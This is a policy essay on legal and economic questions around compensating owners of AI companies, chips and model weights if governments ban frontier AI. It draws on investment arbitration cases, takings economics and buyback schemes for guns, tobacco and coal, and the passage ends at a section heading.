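In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged a rule that health warnings must cover 80% of the front and back of each cigarette packet. It also challenged a rule that allowed only one version of each brand, so that companies couldn't suggest that some versions were safer. Philip Morris claimed about $22m, but it lost and had to pay $7m towards Uruguay's legal costs. The tribunal held that the rules were a valid use of the police power and that a company selling a harmful product should expect regulation to become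 stricter. A government could make the same argument against AI developers that had publicly warned about their own products.

These cases would help a government that banned frontier AI, but none of the bans closed a company's whole business in the country. Philip Morris's business in Uruguay, for example, stayed profitable. The governments also had scientific evidence of harm, including a University of California study of MTBE, whereas a government banning frontier AI would have to rely partly on forecasts.

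### When a public purpose wasn't enough

Tecmed, a Spanish company, ran a hazardous waste site in northern Mexico. In 1998 Mexico refused to renew its permit, which closed the site. The tribunal in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) asked whether the burden on the investor was proportionate to the government's aim. It found that the company's breaches of its permit were minor, that the site posed no serious threat to health or the environment, and that officials had mainly been responding to local opposition. Tecmed had claimed $52m and won about $5.5m plus interest.

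The arbitrators also gave weight to the fact that foreign investors can't vote on the decisions that affect them. Large AI developers have more influence than most voters, so that point would help them less. They would again do better to argue that sealed storage was an alternative to deletion.

Tribunals don't have to follow one another's decisions. *Methanex v. United States* (2011), an analysis by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, concludes that a government can't be sure which approach its arbitrators will take.

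*Eco Oro v. Colombia* shows how a government can win on one claim and still lose on the other. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, had been working since the 1990s on a gold project near Colombia's páramos, high-altitude wetlands that supply much of the country's water. Colombia banned mining there but took years to settle the boundaries of the protected area. The company had invested $250m and sought up to $764m, according to *Eco Oro seeks annulment of tribunal damage ruling*, a Mining.com report.

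In 2021 a majority of the three arbitrators found no expropriation, because the ban was a legitimate measure to protect the environment. A different majority found that Colombia had breached the treaty's minimum standard of treatment in how it carried out the ban. The treaty had an exception for environmental measures, but the majority held that the exception didn't remove the duty to compensate, as IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) reports.

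In July 2024, the tribunal awarded Eco Oro no damages. Latham & Watkins' *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), written by Colombia's lawyers, explains that Eco Oro had failed to prove it would have obtained an environmental licence if Colombia had treated it properly. In its *Application for Annulment* (2025), Eco Oro asked ICSID to annul the damages award. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it claimed profits from a future model that needed a licence, but a claim over a model already lawfully on sale would be easier.

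When investors win, the amount can depend on how the arbitrators value the loss. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), a Canadian company claimed $522m over a silver mine that Peru had stopped after protests. It won about $18m, roughly what it had spent on the mine. But in 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay about $6bn over a mine that had never opened. That included $4bn for lost profits, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026). For the example firm, the choice of valuation method could mean recovering $2.7bn of training costs or a large part of $150bn.

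### How the nuclear and coal claims ended

Neither the German nuclear phase-out nor the Dutch coal ban produced a final treaty ruling on compensation. Vattenfall claimed about €4.7bn from Germany in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. The case ended in 2021 when Germany settled with the nuclear companies.

RWE and Uniper brought claims against the Netherlands under the same treaty in 2021. Uniper agreed to drop its claim as a condition of a German government bailout in 2022. The next year, Germany's highest civil court ruled that EU law didn't allow RWE's arbitration, and RWE withdrew. The EU's Court of Justice had already decided that an investor from one EU country can't use this kind of arbitration against another EU country. The treaty is also limited to energy, so most AI property would fall outside it.

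A claim can influence a government even if no tribunal decides it. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, which opposes this form of arbitration, argues that governments have delayed, weakened or abandoned regulation because of possible claims. It is hard to measure how often that happens, but a finance ministry would probably take seriously a threat to claim billions over an AI ban.

### Which investors have a treaty?

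Many of the largest investors in AI couldn't bring a claim, because no treaty gives them the right to. The table covers claims that investors bring under their own country's treaties.

| Investor's home | Ban by the United States | Ban by Britain | Ban by Germany or France |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not applicable | No | No |
| Britain | No | Not applicable | No |
| Germany or France | No | No | No |
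| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | Yes, if Canada has ratified Britain's entry to the CPTPP | Not until every EU country ratifies the EU–Canada agreement |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |

The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in December 2024, also gives Japanese investors their claim. The United States has investment treaties with nine EU members in central and eastern Europe, including Poland and Romania, but few frontier developers or their main backers come from those countries.

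Methanex couldn't bring its case today, because the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended this kind of arbitration between the United States and Canada, except that claims over older investments were allowed for three more years. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which have both invested in OpenAI, also have no treaty under which they could bring a claim against the United States.

Singapore and South Korea are exceptions because their trade agreements with the United States allow investors to bring claims. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included Singapore's GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Of these three, only GIC comes from a country whose agreement would let it claim against a US ban.

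Even then, the claim would be limited to that investor's share. A Singaporean fund's 1% stake in the example firm would fall from $2bn to $500m, so the fund could claim at most $1.5bn of the $150bn loss. The US government has also long argued that shareholders can't use these treaties to claim for the company's own losses.

The investor must also have an investment in the country imposing the ban. Chips and data centres there would normally qualify. Lightfoot and colleagues think that software and other digital assets could too, but no tribunal has settled the question. A developer that serves British customers from American computers might count as an exporter rather than an investor. They describe a case in which a tribunal rejected a Canadian drug maker's claim against the United States because the company made its products in Canada and only sold them across the border.

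### Could a fund claim through a subsidiary?

An investor whose home country has no investment treaty with the host country can sometimes gain protection by owning its assets through a company in a country that does. Philip Morris, an American company, brought its case against Uruguay through a Swiss subsidiary. An American cloud company might likewise own a British data centre through a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates.

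Quinn Emanuel advises investors to arrange treaty protection early, because a tribunal may treat a later reorganisation as an abuse. For example, after Australia announced plain cigarette packaging in April 2010, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in February 2011 to use Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. A tribunal dismissed the company's claim in 2015, holding that an investor can't restructure to gain treaty protection once there is a reasonable prospect of the measure it later disputes.

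AI investors might still have some time under that test. Sanders and Casar's bill is unlikely to pass, so a tribunal might find that an American ban wasn't yet a reasonable prospect. The risk of losing treaty protection would grow once a committee approved a bill.

Many newer treaties also let a government deny protection to a shell company with no substantial business in its home country. Under those treaties, a fund would need a subsidiary with staff and real operations in that country. Older treaties often lack such a clause, which makes them attractive to investors.

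### Exceptions for security and public welfare

Newer treaties give governments more protection. The CPTPP provides that non-discriminatory rules designed to protect public welfare, including safety, aren't indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. It also lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The US agreements with Singapore and South Korea contain similar protections. Under a footnote to the Korean agreement, arbitrators must accept the security exception once a government invokes it. So even if South Korean investors had a right to bring a claim over a US ban, the United States could defeat the claim by calling the ban a security measure.

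Britain's 1992 treaty with the United Arab Emirates, like most British treaties of its time, contains neither exception. An Abu Dhabi fund could therefore be better placed to claim against Britain than a Japanese company.

Tribunals have disagreed about how to apply security clauses. India cancelled a satellite agreement in 2011, partly to reserve radio frequencies for its armed forces, and two groups of investors brought claims. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* explains that one tribunal rejected India's security defence, while the other reduced the damages after finding that security concerns accounted for 60% of the decision to cancel.

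In a closer technology case that is still undecided, Huawei is claiming damages from Sweden for excluding it from the country's 5G network on security grounds. The tribunal held its main hearing in late 2024, according to ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden, Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). A ruling could show how much evidence arbitrators expect when a government fears future harm from a technology.

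Governments could also write an exception for AI into their treaties. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) argues that existing exceptions are too narrow to cover governments' reasons for regulating AI. One model is the CPTPP, which lets members block investor claims against tobacco controls. Leaving a treaty would be slower, since most treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten years or more after a country withdraws.

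### Three kinds of ban

Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund owns a remote British data centre built for frontier training. It is worth $10bn before a British ban and $2bn afterwards, because few other customers want to rent it. An 80% loss might count as a substantial deprivation, so the success of the fund's claim would depend mainly on the kind of ban.

If Britain banned all frontier training on safety grounds, the fund would probably lose. Britain's case would be strongest if it had published its evidence, consulted owners and given them time to adapt. The fund could cite *Tecmed* and argue that supervised training would have been enough, but most arbitrators would hesitate to substitute their own view of a disputed danger for Parliament's. *Fair and Equitable Treatment of Foreign Investors* (2025) proposes a similar approach for environmental rules, under which a reasonable and non-discriminatory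 rule with a genuine environmental aim would not breach the fair treatment standard unless the government had made specific commitments.

The fund would have a much better claim if the ban exempted British-owned data centres. Most investment treaties require a government to treat foreign investors at least as well as local ones in similar circumstances, and the exemption would undermine the safety argument. But a computing threshold that happened to catch only foreign companies might be lawful. In *Methanex*, the arbitrators compared the company only with American methanol producers, not with the ethanol producers that benefited from the ban. Britain could likewise argue that less capable models are a different product. If an exemption were found unlawful, Britain might argue that it would otherwise have banned everyone, so the fund would have lost the $8bn anyway.

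The fund's case would be strongest if a minister had promised in writing, before it invested, that the site could train frontier models until 2036. The exception in *Methanex* for specific commitments would then apply, and breaking the promise could also be unfair treatment. But not every broken agreement leads to compensation. Mealey's *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (2026) reports that investors lost even though Mexico had abruptly cancelled their contract to build a taxi app for Mexico City. One arbitrator dissented and called the cancellation political.

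## Should governments pay even when the law does not require it?

In the United States and Europe, a government that banned frontier AI for everyone could probably avoid paying for most of the owners' losses, but it could still choose to pay. Economists and lawyers have disagreed about this kind of choice since the 1960s, mainly because they make different assumptions about how investors and governments behave.

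### The cost of resentment

*Property, Utility, and Fairness* (Michelman 1967) compares the settlement costs of paying compensation with the demoralisation costs of not paying it. Settlement costs are the time, effort and money people spend on settling claims. They don't include the compensation itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to owners. Demoralisation costs are the distress of unpaid owners and their sympathisers, plus the work and investment that society loses because other people fear the same treatment. On this view, a government should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs, and should drop the measure if both are higher than its net benefit.

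Suppose an AI ban has a net benefit of $100bn, and settling the owners' claims would take $3bn of lawyers' and officials' time. The government should pay the owners if refusing would deter investors from $10bn of worthwhile projects elsewhere, but not if it would deter them from only $1bn.

Nobody knows how much an uncompensated AI ban would discourage people. Michelman assumed that people find a loss more discouraging when a majority imposes it than when it comes from bad luck, because a majority can target the same people again. He offered no evidence for this. An AI ban would discourage an investor in another industry, such as car manufacturing, only if the investor thought that industry might be next.

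Michelman also listed circumstances that strengthen or weaken an owner's claim, and some of each apply to AI developers. The loss would be heavy and would fall on a few companies, which favours payment. Doubt about whether the ban is worthwhile also favours payment, since a government that pays shows it believes the benefits exceed the costs. But a claim is weaker if the owner had enough influence to win concessions while the law was being made, and AI companies have plenty of influence.

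### How a promise to pay can cause bad investments

Michelman looked mainly at losses people had already suffered. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) asked how the prospect of compensation affects what owners build. They found that if the government's decision doesn't depend on what owners do, investment is efficient when the government pays nothing but not when it pays in full. The reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss.

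Suppose a company can invest $10bn in a frontier project that will return $15bn if there is no ban and nothing if there is one. The project is worthwhile if the chance of a ban is 20%, because the expected return is $12bn, but not if the chance is 50%, because the expected return is then only $7.5bn.

| What the government promises to pay after a ban | Company's expected profit at a 50% chance of a ban | Company's expected profit at a 20% chance |
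|---|---|---|
| Nothing | –$2.5bn | $2bn |
| The $10bn cost | $2.5bn | $4bn |
| The full $15bn | $5bn | $5bn |

The company makes the right choice in both cases without a promise of compensation, but either promise leads it to invest even when it shouldn't. At a 50% chance of a ban, a promise to repay the $10bn cost gives the company an expected profit of $2.5bn and taxpayers an expected bill of $5bn, for an expected loss to society of $2.5bn. At those odds, any promise above $5bn makes the bad investment profitable for the company.

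Compensation can encourage companies to invest too much if they receive it only for investments they have made. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, explain that a fixed payment does not have this effect. If a company would receive $10bn after a ban whether or not it had started a project, the payment would give it no reason to start. A government could approximate a fixed payment by compensating companies only for assets they owned before a set date.

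In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) reached a different result, using a model in which the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But those landowners authorise how much land the government acquires, whereas AI companies would be a small group subject to a decision made by others.

### What changes when companies can influence the odds

The case for paying nothing is weaker if owners can affect the chance of a ban. Blume and colleagues found that, in that situation, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. An owner who expects no payment may build too much, because a sensible government is less likely to take very valuable property.

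AI companies can make a ban less likely by getting other businesses to depend on their models. Suppose the $10bn project would create enough dependence to cut the chance of a ban from 50% to 30%. The expected return would rise to $10.5bn, and the company would invest without any promise of compensation from the government. Its models would be no safer, even though a ban had become less likely. A company that expects no compensation also has more reason to lobby against a ban or hide alarming test results.

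A developer that does not expect compensation also has more reason to make its models safer, if that would make a ban less likely. Miceli and Segerson describe a proposal by the economist Robert Innes to pay only owners who had invested efficiently in what the public values about their land, such as its wildlife. The equivalent for AI would be to compensate only developers that had met their safety duties.

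The example also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the project would cause $4bn of expected harm if no ban came. At a 20% chance of a ban, its expected value to society would be 80% of $11bn, or $8.8bn, which is less than its cost. The company would still expect $12bn and go ahead. So refusing compensation removes one reason to overinvest in frontier AI, but companies would still overinvest if they didn't have to pay for the harm they might cause.

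### Is a ban just another business risk?

Companies often lose money because customers' tastes change or a competitor invents something better, and governments don't usually compensate them. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many ways like these risks.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares legal change to flooding. If the government promises to cover half of all flood losses, people will build on flood plains as if half the danger didn't exist. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects compensation if its product proves harmful will produce too much of it. If the danger was there from the start, Kaplow thinks even an uncompensated ban may be too lenient, because it affects only future sales. He would consider making the manufacturer pay for past harm as well. Such liability would do little about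 the worst AI risks, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

This argument assumes that investors can protect themselves in other ways. Shavell has changed his mind about whether they can buy insurance. In 2008 he opposed using financial relief to insure against legal change, because private insurance markets existed. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014), he says that such insurance is largely unavailable because the losses are correlated. Most insured houses don't burn down in the same year, but an AI ban would trigger every claim at once. If ten companies had each insured a $150bn business, the insurers would owe $1.5tn.

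Kaplow relies more on diversification. A pension fund with 1% of its money in the example firm would lose only 0.75% of its value if a ban cut the firm's value by 75%. Diversification protects the fund less if many of its other shares also depend on AI, but it is still a good reason not to treat large shareholders like people whose houses have burned down.

Because insurance is scarce, Shavell concludes that legal changes should generally be milder than they would otherwise be. But a milder AI ban might leave dangerous models running. Compensation would reduce the financial loss without leaving those models running.

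### When is an exemption better than a payment?

Kaplow prefers compensation to exemption when a government bans a hazardous product. Both encourage companies to invest too much before the ban, but compensated companies at least stop making the product.

Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) defends some exemptions. Suppose a factory already has a safety device that leaves a 7% chance of a $700,000 accident, an expected loss of $49,000. A better device would cut the chance to 5% but cost $20,000, raising the total of expected loss and new spending to $55,000, so the factory should keep the old one. If the accident would instead cost $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4%, replacing the old device would lower the total from $63,000 to $58,000. An exemption is therefore efficient only while the possible harm stays below a certain level.

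Past spending matters in this example only because it left behind something useful, so the firm's $2.7bn of unrecovered training costs is no reason to exempt its model. An exemption should depend on what the model can still do and how much harm it might cause.

Suppose the existing model would provide $5bn more in benefits over its last 12 months than the best lawful substitute. A new model with the same benefits would cost $4bn to train, so its net benefit would be only $1bn. If the expected harm from either model is between $1bn and $5bn, the government should ban the new one and exempt the old one. For a catastrophe costing $10tn, that range corresponds to a probability of between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000 that the model causes it. Above that range, the government should withdraw both.

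That is a narrow range, and nobody can measure such risks accurately. Shavell also warns that exemptions suit existing companies, which can protect themselves without appearing to oppose the new law, and that this may be why there are too many. He thinks exemptions for old power plants should have had a time limit.

### Governments that ignore costs they don't pay

So far the argument has assumed that a government bans something only when the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose instead that a ban would be worth $100bn to the public but would destroy a $150bn business. A government that ignored the owners' loss would impose the ban, leaving society $50bn worse off, whereas having to pay the owners would stop it from doing so. Economists call a government's tendency to count only the costs that fall on its own budget "fiscal illusion".

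In *A constitutional choice model of compensation for takings*, Fischel and Shapiro (1989) imagine citizens choosing a compensation rule before they know whose property the government will take. Each could lose property without being compensated, but each will also pay taxes to compensate others. If a majority will later decide what to take, the citizens choose partial compensation, which restrains the majority without making owners careless.

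Miceli and Segerson proposed another solution in 1994, in which the government compensates owners in full if its measure costs more than it is worth, and otherwise pays nothing. A government that wants to avoid paying will then adopt only worthwhile measures. Owners will expect worthwhile measures and no compensation, so they will invest the right amount.

The difficulty is deciding whether the measure was worthwhile. Kaplow points out that anyone who could tell that a measure was bad would do better to stop it than to pay compensation for it. Even hindsight might not help with an AI ban, because if no catastrophe followed, people would still disagree about whether the ban had prevented one.

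Kaplow also doubts that governments always act too readily. A government doesn't receive the benefits of its laws any more than it bears their costs, so making it pay every cost could lead it to do too little. This objection is especially strong for AI, because much of the benefit of a ban would go to people in other countries. Suppose an American ban was worth $1tn, spread evenly across the world's population. Americans would receive about 4% of that, or $40bn. If the US government had to pay $150bn in compensation, it would probably reject the ban, even though the ban was well worth it for the world.

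The law professor Serkin argues that having to pay compensation restrains local governments better than higher levels of government. Local governments raise most of their money from property taxes and answer to homeowners, who notice the cost. National taxpayers are less likely to notice their share of compensation for an AI ban.

The case for compensation is stronger if a government shuts down one company's model and leaves similar ones running. Kaplow accepts that compensation can protect individuals and small groups against abuse of power. *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* adds that a duty to pay limits politicians' opportunities to profit from takings. For example, a minister who could close any AI company without paying compensation could demand favours for leaving it open.

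### Would it be fair to pay?

The fairness argument for payment is that everyone would benefit from a safer world, so a few companies shouldn't bear the whole cost, especially when their work was legal. The main argument against it is that the companies created the danger. The economist Daniel Bromley, whom Miceli and Segerson quote, called compensation for such rules "indemnification for an inability to continue to impose unwanted costs on others".

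Almost every business imposes some costs on others, as the economist William Fischel pointed out in 1985. He proposed using what a community regards as normal behaviour as the standard for compensation. The government would owe nothing for stopping conduct that falls below that standard, but would have to pay if it demanded more. This doesn't settle the question for AI, because people disagree about whether building frontier models is a normal business or an unusually reckless one.

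Owners also say that they relied on the law as it was. Kaplow considers this circular. Whether investors can expect compensation depends on whether governments usually pay it, so their expectations can't show whether governments should pay.

Under Michelman's more useful test, a refusal to pay is fair if the owner ought to see that people like them would face less risk in the long run if governments consistently refused in such cases than if they paid. AI shareholders would also die in an AI catastrophe, so if a duty to pay $150bn would prevent governments from stopping such dangers, the shareholders have good reason to prefer that governments not have that duty. They lose that reason if the government could easily afford to pay and would impose the ban even if it had to.

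Michelman gives the example of officials who ban aircraft and then vehicles from a wilderness area, forcing the owner of a small hunting camp to close. He thinks fairness clearly requires payment there, even if so few people hear about the closure that demoralisation costs are low. A small landlord with one AI tenant is more like the camp owner than a company that helped start the race is.

### Paying for consent and speed

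The strongest case for paying shareholders is political. A few companies with a lot to lose can organise against a ban more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little safety. Compensation might persuade the companies to stop fighting the ban.

Even a short delay to a ban could be expensive. If a $30bn payment brought a ban forward by a year, and the chance of a $10tn catastrophe during that year were 1%, the payment would avoid $100bn of expected harm. It would also cost society less than $30bn, because most of the money would move from taxpayers to shareholders.

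The payment might not work, though. A company that expects to lose $150bn won't necessarily accept $30bn to stop fighting the ban, and it could take the money and sue for the rest unless the government made it waive its claims. If the ban would have passed just as quickly without the payment, the payment would not have helped pass it. Kaplow adds that payments can buy off opposition to bad laws as well as good ones, and that politicians may pay only the losers with influence.

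The larger objection is that paying companies now could encourage another race later. A surprise payment can't change investments that companies have already made, but Kaplow warns that if a government repeatedly pays after saying it won't, everyone will eventually expect the money. Developers of the next dangerous technology could then invest like the company with the $10bn promise, and so could AI companies if the ban lapsed and they resumed development.

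A government should pay shareholders only if doing so would speed up a ban or make it easier to enforce. It should base the amount on what companies owned before a fixed date, and require them to drop their legal claims and let inspectors verify that they have stopped frontier AI development. Fear of discouraging investment is a much weaker reason to pay. Kaplow notes that discouraging investment in dangerous assets is desirable, unlike a general threat to seize property.

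### Workers and customers

Shareholders chose the risk, would have kept the profits, and can spread their money across many companies, while a worker usually has only one job. An engineer at the example firm who owned $1m of its shares could lose $750,000 and a salary on the same day. The case for compensating the engineer for the shares is weak, because they were a gamble that might have made the engineer rich. There is a stronger case for helping with the lost salary, particularly for technicians and support staff, who are paid less and had no say in what the company built.

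Helping workers also creates less moral hazard. A few months' pay after a ban would hardly affect how many frontier models a company trained, provided the money went to the workers and didn't replace redundancy pay the company already owed.

Customers mostly need time to find a replacement. If a million customers each lost $200 when a model was shut down, and each claim cost $100 to check, the government would spend $100m on checking claims to hand out $200m. A few months' notice could prevent much of the loss, if the model is safe enough to keep running. The company could also refund prepaid subscriptions. A small business that had built its only product on the model would have a stronger claim to help, because it could fail before it found a replacement.

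## What could a compensation scheme for AI assets look like?

A government that chose to pay would need rules on what to buy, how to price it and where to find the money. Governments have already written such rules for banned guns, tobacco quotas, Chinese telecoms equipment and coal power stations, and some of their mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI.

### Price lists and registers

Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304m, an average of A$475 per gun. Officials used magazine advertisements, importers' price lists and retailers' advice to set prices for about 340 models. They paid dealers the retail price of their stock on 1 March 1996, before the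 massacre, so the ban could not have affected that price.

People also handed in things that officials hadn't planned for. An office in the Attorney-General's Department wrongly told the states that the federal government would pay for weapons that were already illegal. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania received about A$2m for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Parliament had to pass a second Act to cover payments for weapons outside the first one. An AI scheme with loose rules could likewise end up buying large stocks of obsolete chips.

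Australian dealers could also claim for lost business, but ministers didn't agree on a formula until July 1997, less than three months before the scheme closed. Australia has since planned another buyback, starting in New South Wales in November 2026. In *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*, the Prime Minister of Australia promises financial help for affected businesses from the outset.

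New Zealand studied the Australian scheme before buying back semi-automatic guns in 2019. People who surrendered guns that were already illegal weren't prosecuted, but they got no compensation. For newly banned guns, consultants set a base price for each model using market prices from just before the Christchurch attacks. The police paid 95% of it for a gun in nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. Dealers who couldn't return their stock to the supplier got back what they had paid for it. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) put the likely compensation at about NZ$120m. Running the scheme cost up to another NZ$35m, nearly double what had been budgeted for it.

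By February 2020 New Zealanders had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Nobody knows whether that was most of them, because police estimates of the total ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. The police knew more about one group, mainly military-style guns, because owners already needed special permission to have them. Police records listed at most 15,037 of these guns. The police had collected 10,009, were still processing 4,211 and had 817 left to trace. A government planning an AI ban should therefore register chips and models well before it offers compensation.

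Canada's experience shows how a lawsuit can complicate a buyback. Canada banned many semi-automatic guns in 2020, 2024 and 2025. Owners must obey the ban but can choose whether to claim compensation (Government of Canada, *Firearms Buyback Program*). The government set aside money to compensate individuals for 136,000 guns (paNOW, *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*, 2026). Owners declared about half that number. Khan's *Feds end firearms buyback program after 67K declared* (2026) puts the number of owners who took part at 37,869.

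Businesses received over C$22m for the first 12,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026). In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and businesses later claimed compensation for nearly 62,000 more guns. The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) says owners won't face prosecution until 90 days after the ruling, which is expected in 2027. But the compensation programme was due to finish by October 2026, so an owner who waits for the ruling could lose the gun and receive no compensation. An AI company with billions at stake could wait much more easily.

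### Where the money came from

Australia paid for its 1996 gun buyback by raising its healthcare tax by 0.2 percentage points for one year. Congress charged a narrower group when it ended the American tobacco quota system in 2004. A quota was the right to sell a certain amount of tobacco, and many owners leased theirs to farmers.

The Congressional Research Service (2005) put the cost of the tobacco quota buyout at about $9.6bn. Quota owners received $7 a pound and active growers $3, in ten equal yearly instalments. Congress based the payments on 2002 quotas, so farmers couldn't raise their payments by planting more once they heard about the plan. Fees on tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the buyout, and Congress capped the total at $10.14bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Support for Tobacco and the 2026 Farm Bill*.

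People who took the tobacco payments could keep growing tobacco. Congress had no objection, because it wanted to end the quotas, not tobacco growing. But without a ban, an AI company could take a payment and then resume frontier development. Congress could also copy the tobacco fees by charging companies that sell tool AI, but this would tax the products it wanted customers to switch to.

The American programme for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment is the closest model for AI hardware. Congress told small telecoms carriers to remove the Chinese equipment as a security risk and promised to reimburse them. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) records that regulators approved $4.98bn of estimated costs but had only $1.9bn to spend. Carriers could at first recover only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's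 *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) borrow the remaining $3.08bn in December 2024, four years after providing the first funds. The FCC repaid the loan in 2026 by auctioning radio frequencies. By June 2026 carriers had certified only 53 of 126 projects as finished. They also blamed late deliveries, bad weather and worker shortages, so the missing money was only part of the problem. Still, a country that thinks a model might cause a catastrophe can't leave it running for years while its legislature looks for funds, so the duty to switch it off should take effect whether or not the payment has arrived.

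### Auctions and negotiated payments

A government can let owners bid for compensation. Germany held auctions in which owners of hard-coal power stations named the sum they would accept to stop burning coal. Each winner received the amount it bid, up to a maximum. In the first round, the regulator wanted to close 4 gigawatts and accepted bids covering 4.8. It paid €317m in total, an average of €66,259 per megawatt, well below the limit of €165,000 (Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*).

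Competition soon weakened. In the third round, owners offered less capacity than the regulator wanted, so every bidder won and the average price rose to €102,799, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). In the last round, in 2023, they offered about 280 megawatts when the regulator wanted 542, as Clean Energy Wire reported. Bids fell short even though the regulator will close the remaining plants by order from 2027 and, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) confirms, their owners will get nothing.

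The auctions were fairly cheap, costing about €700m by early 2023 (Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023)). But some of that money may have gone to plants that would have closed anyway. Frontier Economics also argues in *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* that the rules closed efficient modern plants while older ones kept running, and that low price limits deterred bidders when electricity prices soared.

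Germany negotiated payments with the two companies that owned its largest lignite (brown coal) plants instead of using auctions. German law awards RWE €2.6bn and LEAG €1.75bn, according to the European Commission. World Energy reports that about €1.2bn of LEAG's money is for workers and the repair of old mines, and about €550m is for lost earnings. The government can adjust the lost-earnings sum if energy markets, carbon prices or the closing date change. The weakness of a negotiated payment is that the company knows its own costs much better than officials do.

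An auction could work for AI chips, since many companies own them, but the few frontier developers would hardly compete to offer the lowest price. The government also could not let the losing bidders keep training frontier models. It would have to stop all frontier training on the same day and use the auction only to decide whose surplus chips to buy.

### What to pay for the example firm's chips

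Suppose again that the example firm's $20bn of chips would have sold for $12bn just before the ban and would sell for $8bn afterwards.

| Rule | Government pays | Firm ends up with | Final cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost, and the government takes the chips | $20bn | $20bn | $12bn if it resells them, $20bn if it destroys them |
| Loss after resale, measured from purchase cost | $12bn | $20bn | $12bn |
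| Fall in market value caused by the ban | $4bn | $12bn | $4bn |
| Nothing | Nothing | $8bn | Nothing |

The first two rules cost taxpayers the same if the government can resell the chips for $8bn. Both are too generous, because they compensate the firm for $8bn of value that the chips would have lost to ageing even without a ban. The second also gives the firm no reason to bargain for a good price, since it could sell the chips to a friendly company for $2bn and claim $18bn in compensation.

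If the government pays for chips at all, it should pay only for the fall in market value. It could publish prices for each type and age of chip, much as New Zealand did for guns, and deduct the listed resale price regardless of what the firm received. A firm that sold for more would keep the difference. The list should price complete servers as well as parts. New Zealand's consultants worried that owners would take guns apart because the parts could be worth more than the whole, and firms could do the same with servers.

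Chips are at least easy to count, because they have serial numbers. Inspectors can compare manufacturers' sales records with what they find in a data centre, although smuggled chips would be missing from both. A firm also doesn't have to surrender its chips. If it moved them to a monitored site, as the MIRI draft envisages, the government could reimburse the cost of moving them as the FCC reimburses carriers, using a catalogue of normal costs and checking the invoices.

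The FCC can make a carrier repay everything if it breaks the rules and doesn't fix the violation. But when one company refused to let inspectors into two buildings, the proposed penalty was only $14,000. A frontier developer would barely notice a fine that small, so officials should withhold part of its compensation until they finish their checks.

### Paying for weights that someone could have copied

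A company can hand over its model weights and still have a copy, unlike a gun owner who surrenders a gun to the police. Paying $2.7bn for the example firm's newest model would therefore buy one copy and a promise that there are no others.

The government can make breaking that promise expensive. Suppose a secret copy would be worth $1bn to the firm. If the only penalty were repaying the $2.7bn, the firm could expect to profit from keeping the copy unless the chance of getting caught was above 37%. But American law on false claims generally lets the government recover three times what a fraud cost it, in this case $8.1bn. The firm would then expect to lose money if the chance of getting caught was above about 12%. The same law usually gives a whistleblower who brings a successful case between 15% and 30% of the money, so an engineer who knew about the copy could receive more than $1bn for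 reporting it.

The government has a reason to pay something for weights even if the Constitution doesn't require it, because a company that takes federal money has to certify what it has done to earn it, and a false certificate gives the government a strong case against the company. The payment could be far less than $2.7bn. Before paying, officials should also see the service switched off, watch the deletion at every declared site and check the company's storage records for copies made earlier.

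None of this would catch a thief who had already taken the weights without the company's knowledge. Paying for weights a developer had already published would also be pointless.

The scheme should also avoid paying for the same thing twice. Part of the cost of training a model is wear on the chips that trained it. If the government refunded both the chips' full purchase price and the model's training cost, it would pay the firm twice for some of that wear.

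### Buying out a compute contract

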